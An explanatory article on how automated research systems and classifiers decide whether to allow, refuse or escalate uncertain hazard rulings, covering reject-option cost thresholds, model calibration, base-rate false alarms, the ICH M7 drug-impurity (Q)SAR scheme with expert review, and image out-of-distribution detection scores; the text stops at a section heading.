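# Detecting unfamiliar discoveries and escalating uncertain hazard rulings

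## Allow, refuse or escalate: the basic decision

An automated research system is an AI program that proposes methods, runs experiments or simulations, and uses the results to choose what to try next. To keep such a system away from dangerous work, an operator can give it a list of prohibitions and have it check each new method against them. The check ends in a hazard ruling, a decision to permit or prohibit a method or finding based on the potential harm.

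A hazard list covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Suppose a system looking for ways to clean up plastic waste finds a scheme in which soil bacteria pass a plastic-digesting gene on to their neighbours. Its list covers poisons, explosives and known pathogens, and the scheme is none of these. The scheme may be harmless, or the gene may spread to places where people need plastic to stay intact, and the list can't settle which. If the system can only allow or refuse, it has to guess. Allowing a hazardous item is a miss, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm, which here would deprive the operator of a useful method. (Escalating a harmless item is also a false alarm, but a less serious one.) A wrong decision to allow or refuse looks like any other ruling the system makes, so readers can't tell that it was a guess.

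A system that neither allows nor refuses an experiment can abstain or escalate. Abstaining means declining to give a ruling, whether or not anyone else then looks at the case. Escalating means suspending the work and passing the ruling to a designated reviewer, who may be a person or an institution. The difference matters because if a system abstains and the software around it treats the lack of a ruling as permission, the experiment goes ahead.

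### Four questions that look like one

"Escalate when unsure" sounds like a complete instruction, but it runs together four questions with different answers.

Whether an item is unfamiliar depends on the system's training. Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it comes from a different source or kind than the examples the model learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane.

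An item can be dangerous whether or not the system has seen it before. A new way to crystallise table salt is unfamiliar but safe, while the chemistry of nerve gas has been known for decades. A system that escalates everything new will send the salt method to reviewers unnecessarily, and one that relies on novelty alone will allow requests about nerve gas.

A system's confidence may not reveal that its ruling is unreliable. Li and colleagues point out that the cat-and-dog model may label the airplane a dog with high confidence if the airplane happens to share whatever features separate dogs from cats. The model's uncertainty concerns which of its known labels to assign, not whether any of them fits. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, uses "ambiguity rejection" for inputs near the border between known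 classes and "novelty rejection" for inputs far from anything in the training data. Many common classifiers learn only the border, and according to the survey, such models can support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. A hazard classifier of this type might well flag a borderline pesticide as uncertain but pass the soil bacteria with high confidence.

Finally, escalation helps only if the reviewer has knowledge, time or authority that the system lacks. For a truly new hazard, there may be no such reviewer.

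### What each answer costs

The standard way to choose between ruling and asking is to assign each mistake a number for how serious it is. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on pattern-recognition machines that could decline to classify an input. The version below extends Chow's idea to mistakes that differ in seriousness.

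Let p be the probability that a method is hazardous. Allowing a hazardous method causes a loss L, and refusing a harmless one causes a loss F. Escalating causes a loss c whether or not the method is hazardous, because it takes the same reviewer time and causes the same delay.

| Decision | Cost if hazardous | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | L | 0 | pL |
| Refuse | 0 | F | (1 − p)F |
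| Escalate | c | c | c |

The system should take whichever decision has the lowest expected loss. Allowing is better than escalating when pL < c, or p < c/L. Refusing is better than escalating when (1 − p)F < c, or p > 1 − c/F. The system should escalate when p is between those thresholds.

Suppose the loss is L = 1000 for letting a hazard through, F = 10 for refusing a good method, and c = 1 for a review. The lower threshold is then 1/1000 = 0.001 and the upper one is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The system allows a method below a 0.1% chance of hazard, refuses it above 90%, and escalates everything in between. The middle band is wide because the loss from a review is small compared with the loss from either mistake. It disappears only when c rises above LF/(L + F), which is about 9.9 here. The system then does better to rule by itself, refusing any method with a hazard probability above roughly 1%.

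Setting L = F = 1 gives Chow's rule for two classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in this form, in which a classifier with a rejection cost of 0.2 answers when one class has a probability above 0.8 and otherwise declines. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, gives a general formula for unequal losses, and putting the costs above into it gives the same values of 0.001 and 0.9.

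Each threshold depends on only one of the two kinds of harm. If the worst case becomes ten times worse, with L = 10,000, the threshold for allowing a method drops to 0.0001, while the threshold for refusing one stays at 0.9. Greater stakes therefore lead to escalating some methods that would otherwise have been allowed, but not to refusing more of them, at least as long as the reviewer can be trusted.

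Derner built a working gate of this kind for robots that take instructions in plain language. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then executes, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Derner fitted the gate on household instructions, then tested it unchanged with three small language models, both on household instructions and in a factory cell and on a delivery robot. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On the household set, its average loss per instruction was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for a plain prompt, a prompt that listed the losses, and an agent with no gate. This is good evidence that the calculation works in practice. But the robot had written safety rules, and an instruction counted as unsafe because it broke one of them or came from someone with no right to give it, whereas the soil bacteria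 break no written rule.

### When the reported probability is wrong

The thresholds can lead to bad decisions if the estimate of p is wrong. Suppose the true probability that the bacterial scheme is hazardous is 0.05, but the system reports 0.0001. Because the reported figure is below 0.001, the rule allows the scheme. The system calculates an expected loss of 0.1, but the true expected loss is 0.05 × 1000 = 50, compared with a loss of 1 for asking a question. The opposite error does much less harm. If the true probability is 0.0001 and the system reports 0.05, it escalates needlessly, which adds less than 1 to the expected loss.

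*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the probabilities contain errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that when a language model must either act or escalate, a constant bias in its estimate of its own accuracy raises the expected loss, and a larger bias raises it more. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar result for a small model that can hand a task to a bigger one. The excess loss depends on how accurately the small model estimates its own success, and Shaikh concludes that improving this estimate matters more than a cleverer handover rule.

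Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Claims made at 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten. To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers, each with a stated confidence, and compare them with the truth. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three formulas. Here, s is the stated confidence in an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

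- The calibration gap is the average of s − y. A positive gap means overconfidence.
- Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size.
- The Brier score is the average of (s − y)². Lower is better, and in the long run a model gets its lowest score by stating the probability it really holds.

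For example, suppose a system makes 100 rulings at 90% confidence and gets 80 right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is +0.10, and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. If it had stated 80% confidence, its score would have been 0.16.

Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Overconfidence was worst on hard questions. On the hardest version of a task about guessing a person's age at death, the models stated an average confidence of 34% when the true probability was under 10%. Many of the models were underconfident on easy questions. This is a problem for hazard rulings because a method that fits no known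 category is likely to be a hard case.

Some models do much better. In the *ConfidenceBench* test of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. But a model that scores well on one kind of question may not score well on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave newer models a quiz about reading charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% confidence on average but was right 84% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% on average and being right 97% of the time.

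Averages can also hide large errors within a single test. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes average calibration, where the mean prediction matches the overall rate, from strong calibration, where the match holds at every level of predicted probability. A model can have average calibration and still be wrong about particular subgroups. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalations that the model estimated its own accuracy at 80%, which was close to the actual 78% because errors in individual conditions cancelled out. In those conditions, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loan approvals to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

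A system's claim that a class of methods is hazardous less than once in a thousand is hard to verify, because someone has to check many examples. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent examples contain no hazard is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) bases a proof about rare failures on this quantity. At p = 0.001, a thousand examples would contain no hazard 37% of the time, and getting that below 5% takes about 3,000 examples. The examples also have to resemble the method in question, so this check isn't possible for an unfamiliar method.

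Some methods correct a miscalibrated model after training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the neural networks of the time had become more accurate but worse calibrated, and that rescaling their outputs with a single fitted number corrected much of the miscalibration. But that number is fitted on familiar data, and Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that such corrections fell short on inputs that had drifted away from the training data. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a threshold that bounds the error rate, but its guarantee holds only for new examples similar to the held-out ones.

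### A reviewer who is always right

The rule above, which assigns a fixed loss c to each escalation, is correct only if the reviewer never makes mistakes, and real reviewers do. Suppose the reviewer passes one in twenty hazardous methods but makes no other mistakes. The expected loss from escalating is then 1 + p × 0.05 × 1000, or 1 + 50p. The lower threshold barely changes, from 0.001 to about 0.00105. The upper threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.15, which removes most of the range in which escalating was the best choice, because above 0.15 refusing is safer than relying on a reviewer who might pass a hazardous method.

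Doctors make the same kind of choice when they decide whether to treat, test or do nothing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for a test of imperfect accuracy. The doctor rules the disease out without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treats without waiting for a result if it is above the upper one. Shaikh's version adds the reviewer's skill to the formula. If the reviewer is right with probability q and every error causes a loss of L, a system that has finished its own analysis should escalate only when its chance of being right is below q − c/L. With q = 0.9 and the values of c and L used here, that threshold is 0.899. A system that estimates it is 95% likely to be right should therefore decide the case itself, provided the estimate is accurate.

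### Rare hazards and false alarms

The calculation so far has dealt with one method at a time, but a research system may go through thousands, nearly all of them harmless. If 10 out of 10,000 methods are hazardous, and a detector catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
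| Harmless | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

Of about 509 flags, fewer than 10 are real, so a flagged method has a 1.9% chance of being hazardous. This surprises people who hear "95% accurate" and forget how rare hazards are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in 2000, arguing that a useful intrusion detector needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low. In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1% for half the flags to be real.

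The detector is still useful. A flagged method has a 1.9% chance of being hazardous, which falls between the thresholds of 0.001 and 0.9, where the rule is to escalate. With a perfect reviewer, escalating all 509 flagged methods gives a loss of 509, and the expected half a hazard that the detector misses adds 500, for a total of 1,009. Refusing every flagged method would give a loss of about 5,500, and allowing everything 10,000. A flag from this detector is therefore a good reason to escalate, but not to refuse outright. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on spotting malicious commands among ordinary ones, reaches a similar conclusion. Its detector produced far more false alarms than expected, but the paper still favors having analysts sift through them over loosening the detector and missing a real attack.

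That preference depends on c staying at 1. The reviewer in the example sees about 53 harmless methods for each hazardous one, and may well be reading faster and less carefully by the three-hundredth case. A detector that flags unfamiliar methods would probably make the queue longer, because a research system is meant to find new methods. If it flagged three methods in ten, reviewers would have 3,000 cases to read, at most ten of them hazardous.

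## Drug impurities that fall outside a toxicity model's domain

Since 2014, drug companies have used a system that flags unfamiliar items and escalates them. Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, such as starting materials and by-products, and a few of these can react with DNA and cause mutations that lead to cancer. In June 2014, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, issued a guideline on such impurities called ICH M7. It allows a company to use software to predict from an impurity's structure whether it causes mutations. If the structure is too different from those the software learned from, the company can't simply accept a prediction that the impurity doesn't cause mutations, and an expert normally reviews the case.

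*An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (Honma, 2020) describes M7 as the first international guideline to accept (Q)SAR predictions in place of biological tests in assessing human health risks. *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI* (October 2025) presents M7's combination of two models, a defined domain, and expert judgment as a pattern for overseeing AI in drug regulation more widely.

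The current version is M7(R2), which ICH completed in April 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it that July as *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023). ICH is preparing an addendum on nitrosamines, a family of unusually potent carcinogens. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in May 2025 that the addendum will appear as M7(R3), and the work plan in USP's *ICH M7 & Nitrosamines Impurities* schedules its adoption for May 2028.

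### Five hazard classes

The software predicts the result of the Ames test, in which a laboratory takes bacteria that can't grow without a particular nutrient, exposes them to the chemical, and counts the colonies that have mutated back to growing without the nutrient. By a common rule, the chemical is mutagenic if the treated plate has at least twice as many of these colonies as an untreated one. A test run to regulatory standards costs more than $10,000 per compound, excluding the cost of making the chemical, according to *AmesNet*, a June 2026 paper on a new prediction model. Many impurities can't be collected in large enough amounts to test because they exist only in traces or break down quickly.

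A company first searches for existing laboratory data on the impurity. If there are none, it runs the software. The result is a hazard ruling in one of five classes.

| Class | What is known | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The impurity causes mutations and cancer | Keeps it below a limit specific to that chemical |
| 2 | It causes mutations, but there are no cancer data | Keeps it below a general limit |
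| 3 | It has a suspicious structure unrelated to the drug's own, and there are no mutation data | Keeps it below the general limit or runs an Ames test |
| 4 | It shares its suspicious structure with the drug or a related compound that tested negative | Treats it as non-mutagenic |
| 5 | It has no suspicious structure, or there are enough data to dismiss the concern | Treats it as non-mutagenic |

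The general limit is 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug that people take for more than ten years. In theory, this corresponds to less than one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. FDA calls this risk estimate highly hypothetical and expects the real risk to be much lower.

None of the five classes bans an impurity outright, because even a known carcinogen may stay in the drug below its limit. A company that doubts a class 3 ruling can pay for an Ames test, and a negative result moves the impurity to class 5 regardless of its structure. Few other kinds of hazard ruling can be checked with such a cheap and widely accepted test. For example, no similar test could show whether soil bacteria will spread a plastic-digesting gene.

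### Why the guideline asks for two kinds of model

Chemists understand how most mutagens work. In the 1960s, James and Elizabeth Miller proposed that many carcinogens are electron-seeking molecules, or turn into them in the body, and bond with electron-rich sites in DNA. The part of the molecule that forms the bond is often small. John Ashby later examined 222 chemicals from the US National Toxicology Program and, as Honma recounts, identified 18 substructures associated with cancer in rodents. Toxicologists call these substructures structural alerts.

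An expert rule-based model is a collection of these alerts, written by people, with notes on the features that cancel them. A statistical model is built from chemicals with known Ames results. It uses numbers to represent each chemical's features, such as its fragments and polarity, and learns which features go with a positive test. Both kinds of model rest on the assumption that similar molecules behave similarly, as Kruhlak (2022) states in *Improving (Q)SAR Review with Structure-Data Files (SD Files)*. Both are called (Q)SAR models, for (quantitative) structure–activity relationship.

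M7 calls for one expert rule-based model and one statistical model, and an impurity goes directly into class 5 only if neither finds an alert. A December 2025 review, *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*, reports that more than twenty tools are available.

The two kinds of model make different mistakes. For a 2019 workshop, the organisers chose twenty compounds that they expected to be difficult for the software to classify. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, ran them through two programs made by their employer, Lhasa Limited: Derek Nexus, which uses expert rules, and Sarah Nexus, which is statistical. Compound 11 contained an N-methylol group, which can release formaldehyde. Sarah Nexus predicted that the compound was harmless, with a confidence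 score at which about 75% of its predictions are right. It based this on two other parts of the molecule and did not detect that the N-methylol group was unfamiliar, although its training data contained no N-methylols. Derek Nexus had an alert for the group, and the Ames test was positive.

### How software decides that a molecule is unfamiliar

M7 expects both models to follow five validation principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

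1. The model predicts a defined endpoint, here the result of a standard Ames test.
2. Its algorithm is unambiguous, and the developer discloses it.
3. It has a defined domain of applicability, and it warns the user when it has too little information about a chemical.
4. There are suitable measures of how well it fits its data and how well it predicts new chemicals.
5. Its predictions have a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

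In 2023 the OECD added principles for judging individual predictions as well as whole models.

The third principle deals with unfamiliar items. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) defines the applicability domain as the range of chemicals for which a model's predictions reach a stated level of reliability. Developers set the domain's boundary in several ways.

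One way to check whether a molecule is in the model's domain is to split it into fragments and search for each one in the training data. If any fragment is missing from the data, the molecule is out of domain. Another way is to compare the molecule's structural features with those of every molecule in the training set. If one molecule has a features, the other has b, and they share c, their Tanimoto similarity is c/(a + b − c). For example, two molecules with 40 and 50 features, 30 of them shared, have a similarity of 30/60 = 0.5. The new molecule is out of domain if its similarity to the most similar training molecule is below some cutoff. Image classifiers use distance scores that work on the same principle.

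Rule-based models need a different check because they have no training set. When a molecule triggers no alert, Derek Nexus compares it with a reference set of chemicals that have Ames results. It marks a feature of the molecule as "unclassified" if no reference chemical has that feature, and as "misclassified" if the feature occurs in reference mutagens that triggered no alert.

Because the methods differ, a molecule can be outside one program's domain and inside another's. In a challenge organised by Honma, twelve developers used 17 tools to predict Ames results for 12,140 chemicals over three rounds. In the second round, individual tools gave predictions for between 23% and 100% of the chemicals.

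An out-of-domain result differs from an indeterminate one, where the model has relevant data but the data conflict. The first corresponds to novelty rejection and the second to ambiguity rejection. The FDA's July 2023 questions and answers on M7(R2) state that an impurity can't go directly into class 5 if either model gives an out-of-domain result. An expert can clear it by comparing it with similar chemicals that have Ames results, examining whether its structure could react with DNA, or running another model of the same kind whose domain includes it. If none of these resolves the question, Amberg and colleagues advise running an Ames test or treating the impurity as class 3.

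The FDA adds that a mutagen is unlikely to get an out-of-domain result, because chemists understand well how structure relates to DNA damage. If that were right, an out-of-domain result would almost be a sign of safety.

### What the unfamiliar chemicals turned out to be

Amberg and colleagues could check this because they had asked drug companies to run both kinds of model on chemicals from their own collections that already had Ames results, and to send back the predictions and results without the structures. The companies returned data on 15,886 chemicals, of which 17.25% were mutagenic. The developers had used few of the chemicals to build the models. The table gives the main combinations of predictions, and the last column is the number of chemicals multiplied by the mutagenic share.

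| Statistical model | Expert rules | Chemicals | Mutagenic | Approximate number of mutagens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% | 646 |
| Positive | Negative | 353 | 24.7% | 87 |
| Negative | Positive | 499 | 37.5% | 187 |
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% | 748 |
| Out of domain | Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% | 239 |
| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% | 184 |
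| Out of domain | Indeterminate | 78 | 28.2% | 22 |
| Out of domain | Positive | 296 | 36.2% | 107 |
| Indeterminate | Negative | 668 | 23.2% | 155 |

The results support using two models. A company using only the statistical model would have cleared the 187 mutagens in the third row, and one using only the rules would have cleared the 87 in the second row.

About a quarter of the chemicals (3,959) were outside the domain of at least one model. Roughly 552 of these, or 13.9%, were mutagens, a lower share than in the whole collection. Treating every unfamiliar chemical as hazardous would have stopped about six harmless chemicals for every mutagen it caught. But the FDA's reassurance is too strong, because those 552 are a fifth of all the mutagens in the study.

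The group that both models confidently cleared contained more mutagens, about 646. These chemicals were inside both domains and had no alerts, so a system that escalates only unfamiliar or doubtful cases would have passed all of them. Some may not be real mutagens, because laboratories that repeat an Ames test agree only about 85% of the time. Amberg and colleagues note that the group's mutagen rate, 8.1%, is within the test's margin of disagreement. But the rate was almost the same for a separate set of chemicals in Honma's challenge, where an average of 8% of the chemicals that a tool cleared were mutagens. About 15% of all the chemicals in that set were mutagenic, and the tools caught only 57% of the mutagens on which they gave a prediction.

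An out-of-domain flag is a weak warning of mutagenicity. When the rules found nothing, 11.8% of chemicals outside the statistical model's domain were mutagenic, compared with 8.1% of those that were in domain and predicted negative. The share was also 11.8% for chemicals unfamiliar to both models, so a second flag added no information. An indeterminate result from the statistical model was a much stronger warning. When the rules found nothing, 23.2% of chemicals with that result were mutagenic, about twice the share for out-of-domain chemicals.

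Some statistical models calculate a probability of mutagenicity even for a molecule outside their domain, and Amberg and colleagues found this probability useful. Among out-of-domain chemicals that a rule-based model predicted to be non-mutagenic, 8.8% of the 1,415 with a probability below 0.2 were mutagenic, compared with 17.1% of the 339 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with the higher-probability group.

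Unfamiliarity probably predicts so little here because mutations usually come from a small reactive group, while any part of a molecule can make it unfamiliar. Amberg and colleagues suggest that many of the out-of-domain chemicals were related to new drugs and had no reactive features. Among chemicals for which the rules found an alert, the proportion that was mutagenic was almost the same whether they were outside the statistical model's domain (36.2%) or predicted negative by it (37.5%).

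*ToxLens* (2026), a more recent paper, also supports this. It describes a model that predicts many kinds of toxicity, tested on molecules split into four groups by their similarity to the training set. Accuracy, measured as the chance that the model scores a toxic molecule above a harmless one, rose from 0.77 in the least similar group to 0.86 in the most similar, averaged over all the kinds of toxicity. The expected calibration error fell from 0.13 to 0.08. For one test of binding to the estrogen receptor, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but for the Ames test it changed only modestly. A domain flag that works for one kind of toxicity may therefore be nearly useless for another.

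The guideline clears a group in which 8.1% of chemicals are mutagenic and escalates one in which 11.8% are. Assuming reviewers are always right, this cutoff minimises expected loss only if missing a mutagen is about 8 to 12 times as bad as holding a review. That ratio may be sensible for a trace impurity with a small theoretical risk. If a miss were a thousand times as bad as a review, every group in the table would need a reviewer.

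The study has several weaknesses, most of which Amberg and colleagues point out. They couldn't see the structures, so they couldn't remove chemicals that appeared in more than one collection. They had to translate the outputs of different programs into common categories, and the share of mutagens varied between companies. The most serious problem is that companies have generally tested impurities only when they were in class 3. Impurities that looked harmless mostly went untested, and the few that were tested may not be typical, which could distort both the percentages and the comparisons between groups. Several authors also worked for Lhasa and Leadscope, which make the software.

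### What happened when experts looked

Of the impurities in new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18% had an out-of-domain result. Amberg and colleagues report, from an analysis by Mark Powley, that companies resolved 70% of these cases with expert knowledge, 6% with another model, and 21% with an Ames test or a limit on the impurity. The remaining 3% had no follow-up.

After the company's expert, FDA staff review the submission and can ask the agency's own specialists in computational toxicology to review it too, for example when the company used only one method or its conclusion contradicts the models without explanation. In 2016 the specialists received 217 such requests, covering 473 chemicals. They can run the software again and search for similar chemicals. By 2022, according to Kruhlak, they had a database of about 35,000 structures, with past analyses that help them treat similar cases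 alike.

Kruhlak also says that the FDA's experts review every analysis the agency runs itself, including those where the models agree. For 519 impurities reviewed between May 2016 and April 2017, the experts left 87% of the combined predictions unchanged. They changed 2.1% of the negative predictions to positive and 4.2% of the positive predictions to negative. Of the indeterminate predictions, they changed 61% to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% unresolved.

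Amberg and colleagues conclude that most indeterminate predictions are not meaningful signals, but these figures only record the experts' decisions and don't show whether those decisions were right. In the company data, about 20% of the chemicals with an indeterminate result and no positive one were mutagens, which is compatible with the experts' rulings but doesn't confirm them. The 2.1% is less reassuring, because if the negative group contained anything like 8% mutagens, the experts found only a minority of them. However, the FDA used software from three companies, so its negative group may have contained fewer mutagens.

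The 2019 workshop did compare rulings with test results. Foster and colleagues dropped three of the 20 compounds because their Ames results depend on the solvent. Of the other 17, eight were mutagens and nine were not. In the first results column below, a compound counts as positive if either program gave a positive result.

| | Software alone | After expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagens flagged | 3 | 5 |
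| Mutagens cleared | 3 | 2 |
| Mutagens left without a ruling | 2 | 1 |
| Non-mutagens cleared | 2 | 6 |
| Non-mutagens flagged | 6 | 3 |
| Non-mutagens left without a ruling | 1 | 0 |

Expert review raised the number of correct rulings from 5 to 11. It reduced false alarms more than misses. The sample is tiny, the organisers chose it to be hard, and the experts worked for the company that makes the software, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary impurities.

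The experts still cleared two of the eight mutagens. Escalation is worthwhile less often when the reviewer misses a quarter of hazards. With losses of 1,000 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, refusing an item is better than asking this reviewer once the chance of a hazard exceeds about 3.5%, compared with 90% for a perfect reviewer.

One of the 17, compound 19, contained a nitrogen atom bonded to a fluorine atom and two sulfonyl groups, an arrangement that appeared in neither Derek Nexus's reference set nor Sarah Nexus's training data. Derek Nexus found no alert and gave a negative prediction, but marked the arrangement as unclassified. Sarah Nexus classified the compound as out of domain.

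Foster and colleagues found no Ames results for similar chemicals, so they had to reason from the chemistry. Chemists use compound 19 to attach fluorine to other molecules. It reacts with electron-rich sites on those molecules, and many mutagens react with DNA in the same way. The reviewers had no more data about the unfamiliar group than the software did, but they used this general principle to conclude that the group might itself be the dangerous part. They assigned the compound to class 3, and the Ames test was positive.

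Most out-of-domain cases are easier because similar chemicals exist. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop* (Mishima, Hashizume and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 workshop in Tokyo where a speaker presented imidazole, a small ring-shaped molecule that was out of domain for a statistical program. He judged it negative because it had no DNA-reactive group and similar molecules had tested negative. For harder cases, he proposed replacing parts of the unfamiliar molecule with familiar ones of similar reactivity and running the software on the substitutes. If all of them came out negative, the original would be judged negative too. Participants found this interesting but wanted more validation before anyone used it to judge safety.

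They also disagreed about how far to rely on chemical reasoning. One program had flagged 2-amino-5-chlorobenzotrifluoride, but another speaker had cleared it because all the similar chemicals in a database were negative and a neighbouring group of atoms should block the reaction that makes such compounds mutagenic. Others pointed out that the same kind of group can promote the reaction when it sits elsewhere on the ring. Mishima and colleagues record the conclusion that it would be difficult to call the compound negative without an Ames test. Participants also did not settle how similar two molecules must be before a result for one counts as evidence about the other.

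## Image classifiers shown objects they were never trained on

Researchers have studied out-of-distribution (OOD) detection more in image classifiers than anywhere else. Most use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, as the familiar data, and test whether a detector can pick out pictures that belong to none of those classes. Software can check whether a molecule is familiar by looking for its fragments in the training data, but a photograph has no such list of parts, so an image detector has to work from the numbers that a neural network computes.

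### Scoring an image

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features, then combines these into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

A detector reduces the image to a single score and treats the image as unfamiliar if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the pₖ, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016. Take the classifier that knows only cats and dogs, and suppose it gives a picture of an airplane logits of 8 for dog and 1 for cat. The probability of "dog" is

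e⁸ / (e⁸ + e¹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.999

and the detector accepts the airplane as familiar. Because "cat" and "dog" must share a total probability of 1, the score is low only when the two logits are close together. That also happens with a blurry photo of a dog that could be a cat.

The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

T × log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T)

Here T is an adjustable setting called the temperature. With T = 1, the airplane's energy is log(e⁸ + e¹), or about 8. If photos of real dogs typically produce logits of 15 and 8, their softmax probability is also 0.999, but their energy is about 15. A threshold of 12 would catch the airplane. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that energy and the largest logit were among the most reliable scores in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They think this is because familiar images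 tend to produce larger features, but a particular airplane could still produce large ones.

Other detectors skip the logits and measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score is

−minₖ (z − μₖ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)ᵀ

where z is the image's features, μₖ is the average for class k, and Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) describes how much the features vary within classes. A deviation counts for more in a direction where training images vary little. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance in the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves the score by first scaling every image's features to the same overall length. A simpler alternative measures the distance to the nearest training images, much as toxicity software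 finds the most similar training molecule.

The last kind of score comes from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training images without class labels. The model assigns each image x a likelihood p(x), and the detector flags images with low likelihood.

All of these scores work with a model trained only on familiar images. Outlier exposure changes the training by adding sample outliers and penalising confident answers about them. The classifier minimises

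average ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar images + α × average ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

where y is the correct class, u gives every class the same probability, α sets the weight of the outliers, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a penalty for differing from the target. If the airplane were one of the sample outliers, its penalty would be about 3.5 at probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.5. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards an even split.

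### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. For example, if three familiar images score 9, 8 and 5, and two unfamiliar ones score 6 and 3, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

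A working detector needs a threshold, but AUROC doesn't involve one, so researchers also report FPR@95. This is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR@95. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested a strong classifier, EVA02-L, on a difficult set of unfamiliar images. Its best AUROC was 0.84, but when set to accept 95% of familiar images, it accepted at least 65% of the unfamiliar ones.

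Benchmarks sometimes label familiar images as unfamiliar. *NegRefine* (2025) cites a manual check of two popular collections of "unfamiliar" images, in which 59.5% of the sample from Places and 25.6% of the sample from Textures belonged to an ImageNet class. The benchmark counted detectors as wrong for correctly accepting those images.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because its training data included memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911.

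### Generative models that preferred foreign images

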